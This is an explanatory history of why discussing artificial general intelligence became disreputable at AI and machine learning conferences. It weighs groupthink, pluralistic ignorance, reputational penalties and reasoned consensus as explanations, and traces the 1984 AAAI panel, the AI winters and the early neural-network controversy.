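# How talk of artificial general intelligence came to seem unserious at machine learning conferences

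## The conferences, the claim and what would count as groupthink

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as following a conversation or proving a theorem. Early researchers mostly wrote the rules by hand. Researchers now mostly work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data. Since the 2010s they have mainly used deep learning, which relies on large networks of simple units that loosely imitate brain cells. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions differ and the disagreement over them is part of this history. Before the term spread in the 2000s, people usually said "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people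 at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Some people who worked in machine learning before the 2020s remember that anyone who raised AGI at a major conference risked looking like a crank. To outsiders, though, AGI looks like the field's obvious ambition, and *AI from superintelligence to ChatGPT*, a Works in Progress explainer for general readers, calls it the "holy grail" of AI researchers. Some observers call the earlier dismissiveness groupthink, while others think it was a fair judgement on the machines of the time. More recently, critics have accused AGI enthusiasts of groupthink.

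### How conferences make careers

Computer scientists publish their finished work at conferences, which they usually rank above journals, as *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* explains. In most other sciences, researchers give talks at conferences and publish the finished work in journals. The most important conferences for this report are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), AAAI (the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence).

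Program chairs recruit a committee of reviewers, largely from the people who also submit papers. Authors submit complete papers by a deadline. A handful of reviewers score each paper independently, then read one another's reviews and argue. A more senior committee member weighs the result, and the chairs accept perhaps a quarter of the submissions.

Hiring committees and fellowship panels judge young researchers largely by their papers at these conferences. In the early 2020s, a doctoral student at a leading American university typically led about two such papers in five or six years, while one who went on to a professorship at a top university usually had eight or more. With so few papers to their name, young researchers have little reason to devote one to a subject that reviewers may find silly.

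The verdicts are also noisy. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS split their committee in two and sent a tenth of the submissions to both halves. Each half rejected 57% of the papers that the other half accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by an impressive margin. Discussion does not seem to help much, according to the studies that the herding trial reviews. It brings the members of a panel closer together, but two panels discussing the same paper agree no more than before and often less. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* also cites experiments in which reviewers rated work more highly when its findings matched what they already believed, and rejected identical papers more often under an obscure name than under a famous one.

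A mild distaste for AGI could get many borderline papers rejected without anyone deciding to exclude the topic. But a single rejection proves almost nothing, because a researcher whose AGI paper is rejected cannot tell whether the cause was distaste, bad luck or the paper's quality.

### The claim in three parts

The simplest version of the claim is that AGI became disreputable because of the AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply after researchers failed to keep their promises. Physicists can extrapolate across many orders of magnitude without losing their colleagues' respect, but talk of human-level machines came to sound more like talk of nuclear fusion, which listeners had already heard too many promises about. Because researchers would not discuss AGI, they were very unlikely to discuss its dangers.

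That is three claims: that a norm against the topic existed, that failed promises and slow progress produced it, and that it affected which risks people studied. Either of the first two could be true without the next.

The best evidence that the norm existed comes from records made at the time, such as reviews, calls for papers, surveys and remarks from the podium. Later recollections are weaker evidence because people who turned out to be right tend to exaggerate how widely they were ridiculed.

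Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the fullest account of the cause in *Opening Remarks*, a talk to machine learning researchers at a workshop on alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). He says the field's founders expected human-level AI within about five years. When it failed to arrive, an AI winter followed, and the field sank into "pessimism and hopelessness". Researchers admired any progress at all. Well into the 2010s, he recalls, people around him were sure each year that the advances would stop. Speculation about superintelligence seemed crazy to people whose programs could barely classify tiny images of digits.

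Sutskever has a stake in his account, since he helped build the systems the pessimists doubted and was trying to persuade his audience. In many versions of the claim, the cause is slow progress in theory, because forecasts of AGI had no basis without a scientific account of intelligence. Sutskever instead blames slow computers, on which neural networks could do almost nothing.

If AI winters caused the dismissal of AGI, it should have grown after a winter, and researchers who had lived through one should have been more dismissive than newcomers. Another explanation to rule out is that AGI had no numerical benchmark. Machine learning researchers make progress by agreeing on a benchmark and beating it, so reviewers who wanted a measured improvement would have rejected AGI papers even if no winter had ever happened.

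AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, now or in future. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) use "AI existential safety" for work against dangers morally comparable to, or worse than, extinction. They expect such dangers mainly from systems more capable and general than present ones, so a norm against AGI talk would affect this work most.

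At least one paper limited its argument to suit its readers. Dan Hendrycks, who wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with three colleagues, later explained with Thomas Woodside that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Hendrycks and Woodside then discussed many of the same research areas again, this time giving existential risk as the reason to work on them. So the norm may have changed how researchers justified their work more than the work itself, and a count of papers that mention extinction would not show the difference.

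### Janis's theory and how well it fits

In *Groupthink* (1971), the psychologist Irving Janis asked how very able advisers to American presidents and commanders could have made such blunders as the Bay of Pigs invasion, the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor and the escalations in Korea and Vietnam. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically.

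Janis listed eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, shared rationalisations for ignoring warnings, unquestioned faith in the group's own morality, stereotypes of its opponents, pressure on doubters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards", members who shield the leader from unwelcome information. He drew examples from the Bay of Pigs invasion. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, set out strong objections in a memorandum but barely voiced them in the meetings. When the president went round the table asking for votes, he skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. Robert Kennedy, acting as a mindguard, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him not to push his objections any further.

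Ramon Aldag (2022), in an article also titled *Groupthink*, lists the conditions that Janis thought produced groupthink. Cohesion is necessary but not sufficient. Structural faults also contribute: insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no methodical way of making decisions, and members of similar background and ideology. So does stress from an outside threat or the members' own recent failures.

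A research field is not much like this. It has thousands of members, who work for rival laboratories, have no common leader and face no single decision with a deadline. A panel of reviewers discussing one paper is a closer match. Discussion brings the members of a panel closer to agreement without making different panels agree more with each other, which is at least suggestive of groupthink. Some of the background conditions do apply to a whole field. A discipline trains, reviews and hires its own members, which helps make them insulated and alike, and a field coming out of an AI winter has many recent failures behind it.

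Janis distinguished groupthink, in which members absorb the group's norms and suppress their doubts without meaning to, from deliberate silence out of fear of punishment. He expected fear to matter less as a group grew closer. By that definition, a researcher who believed AGI was coming but kept quiet to protect a job application was not engaging in groupthink. The distinction is less clear in practice. James Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) describes Clark McCauley's reanalysis of six groupthink decisions. In two of them, members had gone along in public without being persuaded in private.

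The theory has also done poorly in tests on the kinds of groups it was meant to explain. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and a larger set of historical cases. Cohesion, the condition Janis cared about most, predicted groupthink poorly in both, and in several experiments the members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. Directive leadership was a better predictor. Groups whose leader pushed a view tended to consider fewer options and share fewer facts. In the historical cases, the best predictors were insulation, a leader promoting a solution, and similarity among members. Aldag is more critical, citing an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 predictions of the model. Two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag also points out that Janis wanted to see practically all of the symptoms before anyone used the term, a rule that hardly anyone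 follows.

Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory. Aldag, writing more than twenty years later, thinks it survives because it makes a good story. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis introduced a collection of papers in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998) and remarked that the contributors held the full range of opinions even though they relied on the same evidence.

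So the word "groupthink" can apply to machine learning only loosely, to mean a wish to agree that damaged judgement. That use is respectable as long as nobody claims the authority of Janis's full model for it. The parts of the model with some support suggest looking for gatekeepers with a known position, members with much the same training, and the lack of a procedure for hearing dissenters. Paul 't Hart refined the model, as Esser also describes, by separating groups that agree in order to avoid facing a likely failure from groups that agree because they see a great success within reach. This distinction will matter for the recent charge against AGI enthusiasts.

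Groupthink shouldn't be inferred from the outcome, because a field can reason well and still be wrong, or reach the right view through pure conformity. Janis began with fiascos and looked for what had gone wrong. Anyone who starts from the AI of the 2020s and looks back at the sceptics of 1995 is doing the same. Aldag complains that some writers count any group process that precedes a bad decision as groupthink, which makes the diagnosis impossible to refute.

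### Three other explanations

A shared dismissal of AGI might instead have been pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because they wrongly believe that most others reject it. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), Dale Miller traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport. Allport's student Daniel Katz found an early example when he surveyed white American fraternity members around 1930. Most said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. But those members believed that most others did object, and most members kept voting to exclude.

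Miller describes two routes to this state. In a large group, people see only some of their peers, and the most visible tend to be those who hold the group's distinctive values most strongly. In a small group, people see everyone but misread them. For example, confused students at a lecture do not raise their hands for fear of looking stupid, see no other hands raised, and conclude that everyone else has understood. Both routes are easy to imagine at a conference where a few famous sceptics speak and the audience stays silent.

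Pluralistic ignorance is the easiest of the explanations to test, because it can be measured by asking researchers what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, then comparing the averages. A large gap in one direction is evidence of pluralistic ignorance. Researchers have run such a survey in the study of language. Without answers to both questions, researchers' silence is not enough to show whether they misjudge their colleagues' views.

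Another possibility is that researchers were prudent to stay silent about AGI, because they were broadly right that their peers would think less of them for raising it. A reputational penalty is the loss of standing that a researcher suffers, or expects to suffer, for raising a topic, whatever the quality of the argument. Evidence for this explanation would be actual penalties, such as work that mentions AGI faring worse than similar work that doesn't. People would also be expected to say more in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and researchers with secure jobs and large reputations to speak first. Testimony that people were afraid is weaker evidence, since they may have feared a penalty that nobody would have imposed.

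The two can reinforce each other. Most of Katz's fraternity members did not privately share the hostility toward the candidates, but they still voted to exclude them. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* describes a similar loop in science, in which self-censorship produces a false consensus that discourages further dissent.

Finally, the researchers may have looked at the evidence and concluded that AGI was too remote to be worth discussing at a conference. Agreement among experts is often a good sign that they are right, and Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. As *Due deference to denialism* describes it, if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and each judges independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 will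 be right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

The value of many opinions depends on how independent they are. *Making better decisions in groups* describes two ways that group members can fail to be independent: they start out with the same knowledge and experience, or they adapt to one another by talking. When estimates are equally reliable but the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand researchers' estimates are equivalent to about five independent ones. A generation of researchers who read the same textbooks and lived through the same AI winter may therefore have had rather fewer independent opinions about AGI than its size would suggest.

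Members of a reasoned consensus should be able to say why they think AGI is far off and what would change their minds, and people from different specialities should reach that conclusion by different routes. A field that treats the question as irresponsible before anyone has offered an argument does not have a reasoned consensus, even if the answer would have been "not for a century". Nor does AGI being remote mean that nobody should study its risks, so a field could have been right about the timing and careless about the risks.

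The explanations come apart most clearly when the facts change, as they did when deep learning began to succeed in the 2010s.

| Explanation | Private view of AGI | View of colleagues | When the evidence shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink, in Janis's sense | Dismissive, with doubts suppressed | Everyone agrees | Members explain the evidence away |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Many take it seriously | Most dismiss it (mistaken) | Private views move and public talk lags |
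| Reputational penalty | Mixed | They will punish the topic (correct) | Secure and famous people speak first |
| Reasoned consensus | Dismissive, for stated reasons | Most agree (correct) | Private views and public talk move together |

The answer may also differ by decade. Sutskever grants that the dismissive attitude was valid in the 1990s and 2000s, and perhaps in the early 2010s, but "certainly not in the late 2010s". If he is right, the same refusal to discuss AGI could have been good judgement in 1995 and habit in 2018.

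## The 1984 panel that warned of an "AI winter", and the collapse that followed

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to do every job in an organisation. He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving powers within a decade. He thought that as machines took over the professions, a growing share of people would be driving elephants and pushing wheelbarrows. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes these forecasts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*.

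Haigh also explains why the founders talked like this. Their computers were expensive, most of the work was done in a handful of laboratories, and almost none of it led to anything a company could sell. The laboratories depended on money from a few government sponsors, above all the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Their leaders had to persuade those sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

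Sponsors could also change their minds. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific committee backed by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, issued a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for that work dried up. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer work that helped explain the brain, but he opposed funding the ambitious research that tried to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

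Haigh, drawing on another historian, Jon Agar, explains that this attack hurt because AI researchers had presented narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence, which left them exposed to anyone who questioned the connection. Lighthill spared the narrow work and condemned the general goal, so a researcher could easily have concluded from his report that it was safer to stay narrow. It is harder to establish whether many did, and the next decade suggests that the most prominent researchers did not.

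### The boom of the early 1980s

By 1984 the field had plenty of money again, thanks to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh describes the most famous example, XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first release used 480 rules to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into manufacturing plans. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

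Governments also launched AI projects. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, which aimed in part to let people talk to computers in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had built some of the first expert systems, campaigned for an American response on the scale of "a kind of space shuttle program". In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, based on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale military use once the hardware improved. Its managers chose self-driving vehicles as a test case.

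The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, which later changed its name but kept the initials) held its annual conference in Austin, Texas, in August 1984. The programme that Allen (1984) passed on to colleagues in *AAAI 84 schedule* ended, apart from the farewells, with a Friday afternoon panel titled "The 'Dark Ages' of AI -- Can We Avoid Them or Survive Them?"

### The panel in Austin

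Drew McDermott of Yale opened the discussion, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. He described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would lead to disaster. In the worst case he imagined for five years later, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its vehicles did not work, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up would fail, and the large companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and everyone would hurriedly rename their projects.

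McDermott said some people were already calling this an "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think that it, or even a milder version, was likely, but he wanted the field to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

McDermott's words are the closest thing in the transcript to a proposed norm of modesty. But they concern what researchers told outsiders, and he went on to ask about businesses, the military, the press and the funding agencies. A researcher could follow his advice, promise sponsors nothing, and still discuss human-level AI with colleagues. The claim about conferences holds only if this restraint spread from what researchers told outsiders to what they told each other.

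Roger Schank, also of Yale, wanted almost the opposite. He said he was worried "not that expectations are too high, but that expectations are too low". He had come to AI twenty years earlier to find out how thinking works and to make machines intelligent, and he remembered early conferences where people argued about these questions. Now they gave slick talks with pretty slides, and students were coming to believe that a doctorate meant building another expert system. Schank had founded companies himself and did not object to building products, only to a field that built nothing else.

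Schank admitted that he had promised too much. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that his goals were very hard, and Schank had replied that he could reach them in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that fifty years might not be enough. He was frightened that fewer people were working on the hard problems as those problems became clearer, and he did not conclude that researchers should choose easier goals.

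Schank also explained how a bust might happen. Large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had read a book or two on the subject. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, and research funding would disappear too. He considered the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

Two panellists did not expect a bust. One of them, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, had worked on naval electronics, where practically every computer project ran into trouble but the government kept buying because enough of them succeeded. When someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had funded speech understanding research from 1970 to 1975 and then cut it back severely, Ohlander put the chances of anything similar happening again at "nil".

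John McDermott, the designer of XCON, argued that customers with wrong expectations would simply become better informed. In his experience they did not believe that "super-intelligent computer programs are right around the corner", and his own plans were often more grandiose than theirs. Schank had met at least one exception, a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies. The developer thought an expert system already contained everything its human expert knew.

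B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk" instead of a winter, in which the bubble would shrink a little rather than burst.

M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, raised the matter closest to AI risk. He had just spent several days at a seminar where members of the public discussed AI, and their exaggerated fears had struck him as much as their exaggerated hopes. People worried that computers would help a powerful few spy on everyone else, that machines would put them out of work, and that life would become rigid and impersonal. He called the second of these the "Frankenstein Anxiety".

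Waldrop said the fears had some basis and advised researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He argued that, just as physicists were expected to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, AI researchers should think soberly about the effects of their work and take a position as a community.

No other panellist took up the suggestion. The questions from the floor were mostly about products, training, funding and the press, and one speaker asked how to calm people down about machines that think. It would be a stretch to call this a taboo, because Waldrop spoke at length at the field's national conference, AAAI printed what he said, and the fears he listed did not include human extinction or machines escaping human control. The exchange shows a field so preoccupied with money that it treated public fears as a publicity problem, even when a sympathetic outsider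 asked it not to.

### Did the reviewers want only finished work?

One of Schank's complaints was that he had heard the programme committee would accept "only completed scientific work" that year. If so, he said, there would be no room for unformed ideas or for small advances on earlier work. He acknowledged that he had not been on the committee or attended many sessions, and that he did not know whether it was true.

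The committee's account in the preface to the proceedings (AAAI, 1984) confirms only part of the rumour. Its members wanted substantial work that was more than a minor advance on the previous year's paper and was explained well enough for a reader to see its "potential impact". That comes close to Schank's point about incremental research, but the preface doesn't require the work to be complete, and "potential impact" seems to leave some room for promising early work. Both McDermotts sat on the committee, and on the panel they neither corrected Schank nor confirmed the rumour.

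The committee was strict. Allen's programme gives 370 submissions and ML Anthology's *AAAI 1984* lists 69 papers, so the committee accepted roughly one in five. The preface gives two reasons for the "perhaps surprisingly small number of papers accepted". AAAI wanted one meeting where people could be sure of excellent work, and it had squeezed the technical papers into two days to make the meeting feel like a smaller conference. At least two committee members read each paper, and then the whole committee met and discussed every submission until it reached a decision. This procedure may well favour papers nobody objects to, whatever the written criteria.

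That autumn AAAI's president, Woodrow Bledsoe, asked for an inquiry into the complaint that the conference's technical sessions had become too large for informal discussion and "too arcane to be relevant". *AAAI-86* (Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 1985) describes this complaint as common.

All this happened during a boom, so the later slump cannot have pushed ambitious, half-formed ideas out of the programme in 1984. Schank blamed the boom itself, because companies paid well for applied work and drew people away from basic science.

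### The bust

McDermott's five-year timeline was about right. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle, and its leaders quietly dropped the Strategic Computing Initiative in favour of high-performance numerical computing. Sales of expert systems slumped, and investors stopped funding start-ups. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Haigh says that everything in McDermott's worst case had happened by 1989.

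That account is slightly oversimplified, and Haigh's own columns include exceptions. DARPA's work on speech recognition went well. The vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars. DEC was still running its expert systems in 1989. In South Korea, publications and funding for AI rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The market for expert systems collapsed because companies that bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to do this. Few companies could afford that, especially when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas in laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with university connections, but became standard business equipment.

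So the product that failed was narrow software with high running costs. Nobody had tried to sell DEC a machine with general intelligence, and the failure of a rule-based configuration program is very weak evidence about whether such a machine is possible. It is not obvious why that failure should have made talk of human-level AI disreputable.

Haigh's slides suggest an answer. He treats AI as a brand that let researchers present even a small project as a step towards the grand aim of reproducing the mind. Expert systems gained prestige from that aim. When they disappointed their buyers, the aim could lose prestige too, although the two had never had much technical connection. This explanation is plausible and fits Agar's reading of Lighthill, but it is still an interpretation.

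Some work did aim at general intelligence. From 1983 Doug Lenat led Cyc, a project to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge in a form a program could reason with. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would know enough to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point, and Haigh thinks one reason may be that nobody could make a single body of knowledge that large consistent. The sceptics of the 1990s have a better argument in Cyc than in XCON, because Cyc was an approach to general intelligence that failed.

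### A smaller field under other names

In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. In *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, Stone (1987) counted some 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors at AAAI's 1986 meeting. Stone also noticed less "mystique, smoke, and hype" than before, so exhibitors had begun to tone down their claims while attendance was still high.

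Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt doctoral students and researchers on temporary contracts. If the winter changed researchers' behaviour by making them fear for their careers, it should have affected these two groups most.

Renaming, the last item in McDermott's worst case, is well documented and began before the winter. During the panel, an audience member from a Fortune 50 company said that its four-person AI group was moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and "trying to drop the term 'AI'" as part of managing expectations. The term "expert systems" had itself served as a less controversial name for AI. A mathematician in the audience, who had watched the job market in mathematics collapse in the late 1960s,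 advised young researchers to be ready to call themselves computer scientists and, if that failed, mathematicians.

After the bust, more people avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence". During the 1990s, developers sold rule-based automation as "business logic". Neural network researchers preferred labels such as "machine learning", partly because the winter had stigmatised the term "AI".

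But some researchers had reasons other than embarrassment for using a different name. IBM's speech recognition group, which from the 1970s trained statistical models on large collections of text, did not think of its work as AI. Neural network researchers also had an older reason to go elsewhere, because the leaders of AI had defined the subject around hand-written symbols and rules, and groups such as AAAI were not very welcoming. Changing a project's label also did not necessarily mean giving up its goal. Some researchers may have hidden an ambition they still held, while others may never have had it.

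The best testimony that researchers had stopped talking about the goal itself comes from Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had sat on AAAI's 1984 programme committee. In a 1991 paper, which Haigh quotes, Brooks wrote that nobody talked any longer about reproducing the whole range of human abilities, and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems" instead.

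A well-placed insider made this remark at the time, so it is better evidence than most later memories. But Brooks was promoting a rival approach, in which robots would become intelligent by interacting with their surroundings as insects do, so he had a motive for making traditional AI sound exhausted. "Nobody" was also an exaggeration, since Lenat was still working on Cyc. And Brooks describes silence rather than ridicule. Researchers may stop talking about a goal because their colleagues would laugh, or because they have nothing new to say about it.

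The retreat probably began before the money ran out. In 1984 Schank was already complaining that people were leaving the hard problems for applied ones. Haigh describes another pressure from the 1970s, when researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity to their standard problems, such as planning and learning. Many turned out to be NP-complete or worse, meaning that every known method for solving them exactly can take impossibly long as the problem grows. Researchers could get around this and make progress in microworlds, artificially simple settings such as a table of toy blocks, but the methods did not carry over to the real world. Researchers could have retreated to subproblems for these reasons even if they had not lost a grant.

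### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The usual history of AI includes two winters. Techopedia, for example, dates the first to 1974–1980 and attributes it to the ALPAC and Lighthill reports. Haigh thinks the first winter did not happen, at least not to the field as a whole.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI and the main place where American researchers shared news and abstracts in the 1970s. It had 1,241 members when Lighthill reported in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, well into the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing explains only part of SIGART's growth. By then, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in English-language books through the 1970s.

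Haigh accepts that some people had a hard time. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use, and the agency, now DARPA, began to attach more conditions to its money. The law grew out of worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, not disappointment with AI. The losses fell mainly on MIT, Stanford and a few other places that were used to large contracts with very few conditions. According to Haigh, researchers at those places were also the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, so the whole field came to remember a few laboratories' setback as its own.

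The 1977 IJCAI conference shows how much influence they had. Nearly a thousand people registered, but Simon and his former students gave three of the nine invited talks, a student of one of those former students gave another, and Marvin Minsky of MIT and John McCarthy of Stanford gave one each. In *Broken Promises*, Garvey (2018) complains more generally that insiders and developers have told the history of AI, usually from a narrowly American point of view.

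Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of robotics and planning, did remember an AI winter in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter*. But Haigh's account would lead us to expect this, because Nilsson worked at the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot project lost its ARPA money.

The Austin transcript also gives Haigh some support. In an hour and a half of discussion about whether AI was heading for a disaster, nobody said the field had just come out of one. Speakers mentioned the cuts to speech research and the failure of machine translation as separate episodes. If there had been a general collapse only a few years earlier, it would have been the obvious comparison.

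Haigh presents his figures as a first step, and they have limits. Joining a special interest group costs little, and membership can grow while grants shrink. Membership also measures interest in AI, not confidence in its larger goals. The figures are enough to rule out a general move away from the subject in the 1970s, but not to show that its leading researchers felt secure.

### From lost money to modesty

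On this evidence, the "repeated winters" were one broad slump, from the late 1980s to about the end of the 1990s, preceded by some local ones. Broken promises did recur, however. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh calls disappointment the main theme of the field's history up to the early 2000s, apart from the brief success of expert systems. People who had watched forecasts fail for thirty years had reason to distrust the next one, whether or not their budgets had been cut. Explaining the distrust by failed forecasts makes for a stronger claim than explaining it by repeated winters, and one closer to the rival reading that scepticism about AGI was a reasonable response to the evidence.

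Losing funding in the 1970s does not seem to have been enough to make researchers at the elite laboratories much more cautious. In the early 1980s, Feigenbaum asked for a space shuttle programme, and Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, set out to encode common sense.

McDermott's remark that the longer-serving researchers were uneasy suggests the opposite, and it fits the prediction that veterans of hard times would be warier than newcomers. But those researchers were worried about other people's expectations. Schank, as much a veteran as anyone on the panel, wanted the field to be more ambitious.

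The winter of the 1990s is a better candidate, and much of the path from lost funding to more modest ambitions is documented. Funding and attendance fell, companies and some researchers dropped the name "AI", and Brooks saw people turn to narrower problems. But the record doesn't show that the slump made researchers think less of colleagues who talked about human-level AI, which is the step that matters most here. Haigh documents a stigma on the name "artificial intelligence". It is reasonable to infer a stigma on the goal as well, but companies could avoid an unfashionable label without caring what anyone said at a conference.

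AAAI also complicated the story in the middle of the winter by trying to make its 1994 conference more adventurous. *AAAI-94 Call for Papers*, posted online by Skalsky (1993), invited promising new ideas and work from neglected areas. Reviewers would ask whether a paper stimulated discussion or introduced an idea that others might develop. A paper could get in with two positive reviews, or by causing "an interesting controversy among the reviewers". This was close to what Schank had wanted ten years earlier.

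In AAAI's registration brochure, *The Twelfth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1994), the programme chairs, Barbara Hayes-Roth and Richard Korf, wrote that they had asked reviewers to act as "scouts" looking for interesting papers rather than "gatekeepers" looking for reasons to reject them. Authors submitted 780 papers, about 30% more than the chairs had expected, and the committee accepted 222, or 28%, compared with about 19% at the boom-time conference of 1984. Sessions on neural networks and genetic algorithms returned after several years' absence, and there were new ones on art and music and on "believable agents".

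The chairs said that they were acting "in response to popular demand" and hoped to restore an atmosphere of "excitement, innovation, controversy". Because they spoke of restoring these qualities, the brochure is good evidence that AAAI's conference had become cautious. It is also evidence that many members disliked the caution and that the organisers could loosen it when they chose to. Haigh likewise finds that the winter made AI more varied, because the loss of faith in the dominant methods left room for others. None of this shows that human-level AI was welcome. It was not among the dozens of content areas in the call for papers, although "philosophical foundations" and "cognitive modeling" were, and the criteria did not warn reviewers against large ambitions.

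Haigh dates the full recovery of attendance to the early 2010s, and AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) calculates that the largest AI conferences grew by about 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, and that six of them drew 27,396 people in 2018. If researchers had kept quiet about AGI mainly because the winter made money and jobs scarce, they should have discussed it noticeably more freely during those years.

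## Neural networks and the reviewers, 1969 to 2012

Neural networks fell out of favour twice before they became the dominant method in AI. Researchers who wrote rules by hand had mostly dismissed them by 1970, and machine learning reviewers became less receptive to them around 2000. Because the method eventually succeeded, its supporters have talked freely about their rejections, and old slides and conference programmes survive to compare with their memories. AGI has no comparable record from these decades, so the history of neural networks is probably the best guide to what reviewers rewarded.

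### The perceptron controversy

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt was developing with ONR funding. In a computer simulation, the perceptron correctly classified squares as on the left or right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

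For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people in the fight that followed. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a former schoolmate of Rosenblatt's, quarrelled with him on stage at conferences so often that people in computing remembered it as a spectator sport. Around 1963 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do, and in 1969 published the results as *Perceptrons*.

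The simplest example of the problem is "exclusive-or", where a unit must fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit adds up *w*₁ for the first input and *w*₂ for the second, and fires when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be below zero. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ exceeds *t* too, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

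A perceptron also has fixed units between the image and the output, and Minsky and Papert assumed that each unit takes input from only a small part of the image. They proved that such a machine cannot determine whether an image contains an odd or even number of black squares, a problem called parity, unless at least one unit takes input from the whole image. They found a similar difficulty in determining whether a figure is all in one piece. An ordinary computer program can do both easily.

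A network can compute exclusive-or with one more unit, which fires only when both inputs are on and then suppresses the output. But nobody knew a good way to train a network with several layers of adjustable connections. Rosenblatt had admitted this in 1962, in a list of fifteen open problems. Minsky and Papert wrote little about such networks beyond an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile". They said researchers should try to confirm or reject that judgement.

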